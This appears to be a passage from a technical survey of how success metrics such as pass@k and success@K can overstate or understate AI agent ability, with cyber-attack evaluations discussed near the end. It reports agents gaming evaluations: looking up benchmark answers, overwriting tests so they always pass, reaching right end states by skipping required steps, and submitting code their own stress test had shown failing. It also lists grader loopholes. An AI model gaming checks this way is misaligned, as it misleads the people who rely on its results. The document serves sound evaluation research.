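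Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years on GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling tasks, and on 26 checked tasks from *τ-bench*, with five runs per task. Success rates rose considerably over that time, while overall reliability improved moderately on *τ-bench* and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled simulated tool failures well, but many did worse when given reworded instructions with the same meaning. Repeating a task with fixed instructions would not reveal that weakness. The study used only one scaffold per benchmark, so the results might differ with another.

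### Severe failures and shared causes

Pass^k treats all failures alike, whether the agent declined a valid refund or deleted the customer's account. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single pass-or-fail result can leave out. It gave 13 agents data-analysis tasks from industrial quality control. At some points the agent must check whether its data are good enough for the next analysis, and stop or change course if they are not. Pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37% across the agents, and pass^3 from 10% to 29%.

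When the data failed the check, the agents took the right course only 19% of the time. Even when they had calculated and reported the failing result correctly, they went on to the wrong step in 201 of 272 cases. Experts read the reports from 32 runs in which the agent had taken a wrong step. In 17, the agent drew conclusions or recommended actions that the data did not support. In the other 15, it left out the invalid result or used an acceptable alternative. Only the reports from the first 17 runs could mislead a factory manager, but the automatic grader marks the step as wrong in all 32.

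Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety by multiplying the probability of a rule violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. They leave this number out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. An agent that causes the worst possible harm in 1% of its runs would still score 0.99 on safety.

The assumption that runs are independent may also fail in real use. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and its runs are independent, its pass^5 is 59% and its success@5 is 99.999%. But if all its failures come from a booking system that is down one day in ten, five runs on the same day will either all succeed or all fail, and both measures will be 90%. Assuming independence therefore gives a pass^5 that is too low and a success@5 that is too high. Benchmarks tend to miss such shared causes of failure because they run in stable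 conditions and restore the environment each time.

### Longer tasks

An agent that is reliable on short tasks may be unreliable on long ones. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need and ran each task three times per scaffold. These were the average success rates over all models with the basic scaffold:

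| Estimated time for a person | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

The models' ranking changed with task length. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, but fell to fourth on the longest, at 66.7%. The decline also depended on the kind of work. On a score that gives credit for completed parts of a task, the models dropped from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Some documents that would take a person most of an hour needed only four to eight tool calls.

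Khanal and colleagues call the order of the models on the longest tasks their "reliability rank". This order is based on pass@1, so it shows which models can do long tasks but gives little information about how consistently they do them. Khanal and colleagues also argue that success falls faster with length than independent errors would predict, because an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. If errors were independent and a task four times as long had four times as many chances to fail, its success rate would be the shorter task's rate raised to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B, this predicts 33% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, but the model achieved 22%.

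The evidence for this argument is weak. By the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better on those tasks than predicted. And if one wrong step is enough to fail a task, staying wrong afterwards cannot lower the success rate further. The longer tasks may instead have been harder from the start. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it completed the first part rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest.

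### Does pass@k suit agents?

In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (January 2026), Marc Brooker, an engineer who works on agents at Amazon Web Services, argues that pass@k is rarely the right measure for agents. He points out that almost anything looks good with a large enough k. For example, a twenty-sided die that "passes" on one number fails 95% of the time, but its pass@100 is 99.4%. Brooker argues that people who use an agent conclude it is broken if it works only once in ten tries. They also give it jobs with several steps and are satisfied only if every step works, which is closer to what pass^k measures.

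Brooker accepts pass@k where tasks are simple, evaluators are reliable and no human is in the loop. Repeated attempts are then worthwhile, because the cost grows linearly with the number of runs while the chance that they all fail shrinks exponentially. If an agent has a $p = 0.5$ chance of success on each run and stops at its first success or after five runs, it needs 1.9 runs on average and succeeds 97% of the time.

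Anthropic takes a more favourable view of pass@k, recommending it for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users expect the same result every time. It adds that for coding agents the success rate on the first try is often the most interesting number. The two sides therefore agree on much of the principle and disagree mainly about how often one success is enough.

Whether success@K reflects practical use depends on three conditions. The user needs an automatic check that recognises a success, since the benchmark's grader is not available outside the benchmark, and an imperfect check lets some wrong results through. Failed attempts must do no lasting damage, and extra runs must cost little compared with the value of a success. Fixing a bug that has good tests can meet all three conditions, because the agent can work in a separate copy of the code and discard every patch that fails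 the tests.

For most tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench, a real company could not rely on repeated attempts. The benchmark can recognise Kimi-K3's successes because it has a stored copy of the correct final database, which a company would not have. A wrong refund from the first attempt would also still be in place when the second began. Brooker's objection therefore holds for work like this, and Kimi-K3's pass@20 of 94% is weak evidence of how useful the model would be.

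His point about jobs with several steps is weaker when each step is checked separately. If an agent succeeds at each of ten steps 95% of the time, it completes the whole job 60% of the time. With a perfect check and up to three attempts per step, the completion rate rises to 99.9%.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs less reliability when a person approves its work before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may make a good assistant, they write, yet be unacceptable if it acts alone. Brooker, by contrast, accepts pass@k only when no person is involved. The two views are compatible because a reviewer can stop a bad result from doing harm but has to spend time on every attempt. A programmer who must read five patches to find one that works may prefer an agent with a lower success@5 and a higher pass@1.

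## When does success@K make an agent look more able than it is?

A user without the benchmark's grader may pick a wrong patch even when one of the agent's five is right. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the resulting loss the generation-verification gap and measures it as pass@K minus the success rate after selection.

### Picking the right run

Suppose a user runs an agent until a checker accepts a result, and then keeps that result. The checker accepts every correct result, but also a share $e$ of the wrong ones. A single run produces a correct accepted result with probability $p$ and a wrong accepted result with probability $(1-p)e$. The chance that an accepted result is correct is therefore

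$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)e} .$$

K does not appear in this formula, so more runs cannot make an accepted result more likely to be correct. With $p = 0.1$ and $e = 0.05$, an accepted result is correct 69% of the time. With up to 22 runs, success@K is 90%, but the user gets a correct result only 67% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan describe this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They used the original unit tests of HumanEval and MBPP to accept or reject programs, and much larger test sets for the same problems to decide which programs were correct. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Even with unlimited attempts, some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because their accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts.

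They also gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even though making more attempts carried no penalty of its own.

The best number of runs per task is small because the first few runs usually solve the easy tasks, which leaves mostly hard ones for later runs. In the four-task example, the success probabilities are 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and the checker accepts 5% of wrong results. If each accepted wrong result carries a penalty of 1, the total value peaks at five runs per task. A sixth run loses more through wrong results on task D, which the agent never solves, than it gains on tasks B and C. With a penalty of 4, the total value peaks at one run.

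These experiments used short Python functions and models from 2024. In *SkillTV-Bench*, Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested selection for agents, using stored runs from 14 tasks that each had both successes and failures. A run picked at random succeeded 22.9% of the time. They then drew ten runs per task, had a judge mark each as a success or a failure, and picked at random from those marked as successes.

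| Judge | Success rate of the chosen run |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a scoring guide for each task | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent that can inspect the files | 33.9% |
| The same agent with instructions refined on earlier mistakes | 45.5% |

Each task had only about 15 runs to draw from, so ten draws would include a successful run at least about two-thirds of the time. The judges' main mistake was accepting failures that looked plausible. Without the tools or the guide, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 91.5% of the successful runs, but only 25.8% of the runs it accepted were successes, compared with 23% of all runs.

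Choosing the right run matters less when most tasks are easy for the agent. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used five runs on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All five succeeded on 50 tasks and at least one succeeded on 86, for a success@5 of 97%. A judge that scored the written record of each run chose a successful one on 74 tasks. Its scores barely separated the runs on tasks with mixed results, where 139 of 180 scores lay between 0.45 and 0.55.

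Sun and colleagues' own system used the same model and reached 80 tasks. It works out the requirements from the task description without seeing the agent's account of its work, then runs checks on the files the agent left behind. But they gave it credit whenever a successful run was among those tied for first place, so a user who has to pick one run might do worse.

Training a model specifically to judge runs also helps. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 90.2% when a trained judge with 4 billion parameters chose among the runs, and 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among the same runs.

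The selection gap affects how useful the agent is, but not what it can do, since one of its runs did produce the right result. Evaluators can show this gap by reporting the success rate after selection next to success@K, along with the checker they used and how they handled ties.

### Wrong results that pass the grader

If the grader itself makes mistakes, success@K can include tasks that the agent never solved. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a failed run passes. On a task the agent cannot do, the chance of at least one false pass in K runs is

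$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^K .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this is 2% for one run, 10% for five and 64% for fifty. A grader can therefore be accurate enough for pass@1 but too inaccurate for success@50.

The calculation assumes that the grader's errors are independent from run to run. If the grader passes everything on 2% of the tasks and makes no mistakes on the rest, its errors add at most 2 percentage points to success@K, however large K is. An evaluator therefore needs to know how the errors are spread across tasks as well as how common they are.

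*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten agent benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them judged results. In the airline part of *τ-bench*, 38% of the tasks were deliberately impossible, and the correct outcome was an unchanged database. An agent that returned empty responses passed all of these tasks, so it would score 38% at every K.

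Zhu and colleagues found that the grader in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites, could pass failed attacks. One type of attack makes a database pause by sending it a SLEEP command. The grader only looked for the word SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass even if the attack didn't work. This error raised scores by 32.5%. Whether a failed run passes depends on what the agent happens to try, so an agent given more runs has more chances to pass by mistake.

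An agent can also get a correct result without doing the task. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found in the logs of agent runs that some agents had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face to get the answers. A grader that compares only the final answer cannot detect this.

Even well-known coding benchmarks accept many wrong patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to help write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. They first added tests for relevant code that the existing tests did not reach. Then they had a model write subtly wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch those. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of these (19.8%) failed the new ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

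The leading agent failed 37.8% of the tasks under the stronger tests. The original tests had wrongly passed it on 16.6% of all tasks, or 44% of those it failed. Putting 44% into the formula above would greatly exaggerate the effect of more runs, because the false passes are concentrated in certain tasks. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for only half of the tasks, and 25 wrong patches had passed on a single Django task. An agent may pass a weak test on its first attempt, in which case nine more attempts would not raise its score on that task. The audit used one submission per agent and task, so it does not show how quickly false passes increase with K.

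The new tests may also reject some correct patches. Yu and colleagues loosened tests that rejected valid alternatives, but relied on language models to decide which were valid. But audits can also miss errors. An earlier audit, *UTBoost* (2025), found 169 wrong patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, but according to Yu and colleagues it strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 tasks.

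Sun and colleagues describe a wrong solution that would be hard to catch by reading it. The task was to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and the matching eigenvector. The agent's solution used a shortcut for two-by-two matrices that fails when rounding wipes out a small difference between two large numbers. The benchmark tested correctness on only one random matrix of each size, and its speed test discarded the results. The failing example had entries of around $10^{23}$ next to entries below 1, so many users would never encounter the fault. Still, the agent submitted the program even though its own stress test had shown a failure.

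Evaluators can test a grader on known failures before they use it. *ARE-bench* (2026) gives its grader an empty submission, which should score near zero, and a fabricated one that looks complete, which should score clearly below real runs. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, both graders rejected every empty run. A person then checked 120 real runs and still found eight faulty tasks, including one where the agent had to join a meeting but could pass without the required passcode.

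Passing runs need the closest reading when they are rare. If a grader wrongly passes 2% of failed runs, fifty runs at an impossible task will produce one pass on average, so a single pass in fifty is weak evidence that the agent can do the task. Grader errors, unlike the selection gap, distort the measurement of ability.

### Success by chance

Even a correct grader can pass a lucky guess, as in Brooker's example of a twenty-sided die. An agent that picks at random among 30 possible answers has a success@K of 3% with one run, 16% with five and 82% with fifty.

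*Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 100% on them with 8,192 attempts. Dragoi and colleagues attribute this to the small number of answers.

The simplest remedy is to compare the agent's score with that of a random guesser given the same number of runs. On a task with 30 possible answers, an agent with a 10% chance of success per run ($p = 0.1$) scores 41% at K = 5, well above the guesser's 16%. At K = 50, the agent scores over 99% and the guesser 82%, so the agent's score is much weaker evidence of ability. On a task such as fixing a bug in a large program, the guesser would score close to zero at any practical K.

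Some graders let an agent make all its guesses in one run. On a few *τ-bench* tasks, the grader only checked whether the reply contained certain text. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent could pass these tasks by copying the whole database into its reply. A baseline should therefore include simple tricks like this as well as random answers.

Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure that requires a minimum share of successful runs. Cover@τ is the share of tasks on which the per-run success probability is at least $\tau$. In the four-task example, going by the observed success rates, Cover@0.1 is 75%, Cover@0.2 is 50% and Cover@0.8 is 25%. They also show that pass@k is a weighted average of this measure over all thresholds:

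$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau .$$

Pass@$k$ is a weighted average of Cover@$t$, the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction $t$ of its attempts. At $k = 1$, all thresholds $t$ have equal weight. As $k$ grows, more of the weight goes to thresholds near zero, and the average threshold is $1/(k+1)$. Pass@99 therefore mostly reflects whether the model succeeds on about one attempt in a hundred. Across five kinds of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 14.9% of problems on at least 20% of attempts (Cover@0.2), but 1.1% on at least 80% (Cover@0.8).

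However, the threshold is arbitrary and can exclude real ability, such as that of an agent that finds a valid proof once in a thousand runs. Cover@τ is also hard to estimate from a few runs. An agent whose true success probability on a task is exactly 0.2 will get the required two or more successes in ten runs only 62% of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, use a different measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the written reasoning are correct. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) This excludes lucky guesses but still counts rare, sound solutions. They used a language model with 8 billion parameters to check the reasoning, confirmed the model's reliability by hand on some examples, and calculated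 scores for K up to 1,024. But the checker can make mistakes, and at such a large K even a low rate of wrongly approved reasoning could inflate the score.

How an agent reached a result may matter more than the reasoning it wrote down. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas of "corrupt success", in which an agent reaches the right end state but breaks the required procedure. They found it in 27% to 78% of reported successes. An agent might, for example, issue a valid refund without checking who asked for it. If following the procedure is part of the task, such a run should count as a failure.

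Lucky answers concern ability itself, because they make success@K rise without any skill at the task.

### Actions that a reset would undo

The evaluator's reset undoes a payment sent in a failed run, but outside a benchmark the money is gone. In its log search, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* also found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. If a later run books the flight correctly, the task counts as a full success under success@K, despite the earlier charge.

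Suppose that each run succeeds with probability $p$, does lasting damage with probability $h$, and otherwise fails harmlessly. The chance of a success within K runs, before any damage, is

$$\frac{p}{p+h}\left[1-(1-p-h)^K\right] .$$

If each run has a 10% chance of success ($p = 0.1$) and a 5% chance of doing damage instead ($h = 0.05$), success@5 is 41%, but the chance of succeeding within five runs before any damage is 37%. The chance of damage before any success is 19%. With unlimited runs, success@K approaches 100%, but one user in three suffers damage first.

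*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) notes that methods that spend more computation on interactive agents must account for runs that change their environment. One option is to have the agent propose several next steps and execute only the one a checker picks. Working on a copy of the environment or asking a person for approval can also prevent damage. An evaluator can report how often at least one of K runs did harm. If each run has a 5% chance of doing harm, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five independent runs will do so.

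Lasting damage limits an agent's usefulness. It does not show that the agent was unable to complete the task in a fresh environment.

An incomplete reset, by contrast, can make the ability score itself wrong. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance on a task, but its first success leaves the solution in a shared folder and every later run copies it. Over ten runs, the measured pass@1 would average 41% instead of 10%, and the estimate of success@5 would average 62% instead of 41%. The later successes depend on the first and show only that the agent can find and copy a file.

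The evaluator's own files can leak too. Zhu and colleagues report that KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where a submitted program could read them. In SWE-Lancer, agents could overwrite the tests with ones that always passed and score 100% without solving any task. Zhu and colleagues advise evaluators to clear all data before each new task and keep the answers where the agent cannot reach them. If a task is run several times, evaluators have to clear the data before every run. Running the tasks in a different order, or comparing early runs with late ones, can help reveal a leak.

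### Comparing scores at different K or cost

One agent's success@5 will usually look good next to another agent's pass@1, even if the second agent is better. This mismatch is easy to miss when a system makes its extra attempts internally. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* compares 90.2%, achieved by using its trained judge to choose among several runs, with 81.8% for single runs of Claude Opus 4.6. The difference does not show that one underlying agent is more able than the other.

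Two systems can do different amounts of work even when each makes one official attempt. Sun and colleagues also used their verification system to check an agent while it worked. The agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks with the system and 63 without it. But runs took about ten times as long with the system, which could send the agent back to work up to three times after a final answer. Sun and colleagues leave a comparison at equal compute to future work, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the checks and how much from the extra work.

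In *AI Agents That Matter* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues made such a comparison on HumanEval. They tested three complex agents that debug their programs, reflect on mistakes or search through alternatives. As baselines, they used three simple strategies that relied on the example tests supplied with each problem:

- Retry the same model up to five times until the program passes the example tests.
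- Do the same, but raise the temperature with each attempt.
- Start with a cheap model and move to a more expensive one after each failure.

The second strategy was about as accurate as the best complex agent. Of the three complex agents, Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than this strategy, and LATS cost over 50 times more. The benefits that developers had attributed to reflection or debugging may therefore have come largely from making more attempts. According to the paper, complex methods might still help on tasks harder than HumanEval's short functions.

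Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against cost. An agent is worth considering if no other agent is both cheaper and more accurate. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* applies this to nine models and nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

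Success@K scores don't allow a fair comparison of two agents' ability if K differs between them. If K is the same but the agents' costs differ, the scores can still show fairly what each agent achieves in K runs, but be a poor guide to which one to use.

The choice between agents also depends on the checker. Suppose agent X costs $2 per run and succeeds 30% of the time, while agent Y costs $0.20 per run and succeeds 10% of the time. At K = 5, X scores 83% and Y scores 41%. The table compares them at the same maximum budget per task instead of the same K. Runs stop at the first result the checker accepts, and the table shows how often the user ends up with a correct result.

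| Budget | Checker | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Perfect | 30% | 65% |
| $10 | Perfect | 83% | 99% |
| $2 | Accepts 5% of wrong results | 30% | 55% |
| $10 | Accepts 5% of wrong results | 78% | 69% |

With a perfect checker, the cheap agent is better at both budgets. With the imperfect checker, it is better at $2 but worse at $10, because its extra runs also produce more wrong results that the checker can accept.

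## When do success@K and finish rate make an agent look less able than it is?

An agent that fails ten runs in a row may still be able to do the task. If its chance of success on each run is 1%, it has a 90% chance of failing all ten runs, but a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 runs.

### What ten failures rule out

An upper confidence bound shows how large $p$ could still be. At 95% confidence, it is the value of $p$ at which $n$ failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

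$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For ten failures, the bound is 26%. Task D in the four-task example could therefore have a success@5 as high as 78%, although its estimate is 0. The bound is roughly $3/n$ for $n$ failures, so 100 failures lower it to 3%, and 299 lower it to just below 1%.

Failures on other tasks are only weak evidence that an agent can't do a particular task. Suppose an agent fails all ten runs at each of 50 tasks. These 500 failures put its pass@1 over the whole benchmark below 0.6%, with 95% confidence. But its success rate $p$ on one task could still be 26%, since averaging 26% with 49 zeros gives only 0.5%.

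The difference between a 0% and a 1% success rate hardly matters for an agent that books flights, but it can matter a lot for a dangerous ability such as breaking into computer networks, where one success may be enough and the attacker chooses K. At $p = 0.01$, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports an average cost of around $10 per run at a limit of 50 million tokens, so 300 runs would cost about $3,000. This calculation assumes that failures have no consequences, but on a well-defended network an early failure might alert the defenders and end the campaign.

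Evaluators can miss a rare success by stopping too soon. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a tool that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough. In tests, the tool cut the planned number of runs by 57% to 97%. The estimate soon looks stable when every run fails, so the tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

A small K can also hide a rare ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists hacking benchmarks on which AISI reports pass@1, Anthropic pass@8, and OpenAI pass@12 or pass@16. An agent with $p = 0.05$ on every task would score 5% in pass@1 but 56% in pass@16.

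### Estimating rare success from milestones

Running a long task hundreds of times is expensive. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead divided tasks into milestones that the agent must pass in order. They started the agent from a prepared state before each milestone, measured how often it passed, and multiplied these rates to estimate $p$ for the whole task.

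This can give a much more precise estimate. If an agent passes each of two milestones 10% of the time, $p$ is 1%. A set of 100 complete runs has a 37% chance of containing no successes, and estimating $p$ from such a set gives a standard error of 1 percentage point. Using 100 runs at each milestone instead reduces the standard error to 0.43 points.

But the product is correct only if every successful run passes the same milestones in the same order. Many tasks can be completed in several ways. A programmer can fix three bugs in any order, or build a website with any of a dozen tools. If an agent succeeds by the expected route in 1% of its runs and by other routes in another 3%, the product is 1% when the true success rate is 4%. This error is serious in a safety test because it makes a dangerous agent look safer than it is.

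The prepared states can bias the estimate in either direction. An agent that starts from a person's tidy work may find the next step easier than it would after its own messy attempt. Or it may do worse because it has to continue an approach it would not have chosen.

Sometimes an agent fails every run at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what that record guarantees about a long series of attempts, which depends on whether a failure erases earlier progress. Suppose an agent must pass four milestones and makes 40 attempts, each at one milestone and with a 10% chance of passing. It completes the task 0.3% of the time if every failure sends it back to the start, but 58% of the time if it keeps the milestones it has passed.

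With ten failures at each of four milestones, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can guarantee with 97.5% confidence that the agent's probability of completing the task is at most 1% over 169 attempts, if failures erase all progress. If the agent keeps its progress, the guarantee covers only 10 attempts. Both figures rest on two assumptions that the test cannot check: that there is no other route to the goal, and that the agent is never better at a milestone in real use than it was from the prepared state.

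### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The same runs can look very different when measured by finish rate and by average steps completed, as AISI's simulation "The Last Ones" shows. An agent has to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network, a task estimated to take a human expert 20 hours. Each run has a limit of 100 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, finishing in 3 of 10 runs and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps but never finished.

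The rate of full completion is the most direct measure of whether an attack would work, but an estimate from ten runs is very uncertain. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for $p$ is 7% to 65%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the simulation in 6 of 10 runs. The interval for that result is 26% to 88%, so some of the apparent improvement could be luck.

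Success@K most closely reflects the position of an attacker who can try several times without being caught. Estimated success@5 is 92% for the first version and 100% for the later one. A single run can change the estimate considerably. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10 runs, but dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had earlier reported 2, which would lower its estimated success@5 from 92% to 78%.

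The average number of steps shows progress that the other two measures miss. Opus 4.6 scores zero on both, yet it got halfway through the attack. It is harder to tell how close it was to completing the attack, because the remaining steps may be more difficult. Mythos Preview's runs also differed widely, which its average doesn't show. Most of its lead over Opus 4.6 came from its three complete runs, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

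The first version of Mythos Preview never completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this was weak evidence about the model's skill with industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. The later version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave the later version to its partner organisations in April, so the first published results understated the ability of the model in use.

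Newer models have since completed Zero Energy, a harder simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. Counting that run as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 100% to 92% for a reason unrelated to the agent.

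Twelve successes in 12 runs imply with 95% confidence that $p$ is above 78%, so an attacker would rarely need a second attempt in these conditions. Real conditions may be harder. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards.

### Budgets that end runs too soon

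According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, success@K would have been zero at every K, even though some models could complete the task with more tokens. Finish rate would not have revealed this ability either, because it doesn't distinguish an agent that was making steady progress at the cutoff from one that was stuck.

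Agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer. In AISI's data on hacking and software tasks, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Around 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solvable only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and on every attempt at the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

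A larger token budget doesn't always help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and measured the average gain over the usual limit.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
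| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the programming benchmarks rose little, partly because the usual limits on those benchmarks are already high. The gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because it was measured on only 12 tasks and varied widely between models.

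To check whether a limit is high enough, McFadyen and colleagues calculate how fast the score $y$ is still rising when the runs reach it:

$$g=\frac{y(\text{limit})-y(\text{limit}/2)}{\log_{10}2}.$$

If an agent scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million, $g$ is 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so its score at 10 million is probably well below what it could reach with more tokens. A curve counts as nearly flat when $g$ is below 1 point. By this test, the later version of Mythos Preview had levelled off on The Last Ones before 100 million tokens, while the first version's average was still rising at that limit. A flat curve doesn't prove that the agent can't score higher, though, because another scaffold might use the extra tokens better.

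AISI and the security company Irregular calculated the cost per success at different token limits. It falls at first, as runs get enough room to succeed, then rises when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that are unlikely to succeed. The limit with the lowest cost per success suits someone who wants work done at a good price, but a safety evaluator may need a higher limit to find the tasks that the agent solves only after a long time.

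### One long run or ten short ones

Extra runs cannot always make up for a tight token limit on each run. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* suggests that this is because the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed at a given task varies within a fairly narrow range on a logarithmic scale. Suppose an agent always solves a task eventually, after a median of 20 million tokens, and needs between 10 and 40 million in about two-thirds of its runs. One run with a limit of 20 million succeeds half the time. Ten runs with a limit of 2 million each have the same total limit, but the chance that any of them succeeds is less than 1%.

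McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. At the highest total budget they tested, the ten short runs had the better average score on all five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, pass@10 was 60.6%, compared with 41.7% for a single long run. The advantage on SWE-Bench Pro was only 2.8 points, and it appeared only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens, because below that each short run had too few tokens.

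Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run than with ten short ones, even at the highest budget. An evaluator who reports only success@10 with short runs may therefore underestimate the newest models most.

*GSO (2025)*, a benchmark in which agents make software run faster, found the opposite. Across limits of 50 to 400 steps and one to eight runs per task, several short runs were a better use of the budget than fewer long ones. The paper attributes this to greater variety between runs. Its older models may partly explain the difference, but the best way to divide a budget also depends on the task.

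### Runs that cannot learn from earlier failures

The runs in success@K are independent, so an agent cannot use what went wrong in one run to do better in the next. Real users can often pass that information on. For example, a programmer who sees a test fail will usually show the agent the error and ask it to try again.

McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect by letting agents submit up to 999 answers within a run. Agents were told whether each answer was correct in one condition, and only that it had been saved in the other. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions raised the share of solved questions by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback made no clear difference to success on the other three benchmarks.

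These scores count a run as successful if any of its answers is correct, so without feedback a user might not know which answer to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro. Feedback on correctness is realistic when a user can run tests or check a proof, but less realistic when someone asks a medical question and does not know the answer.

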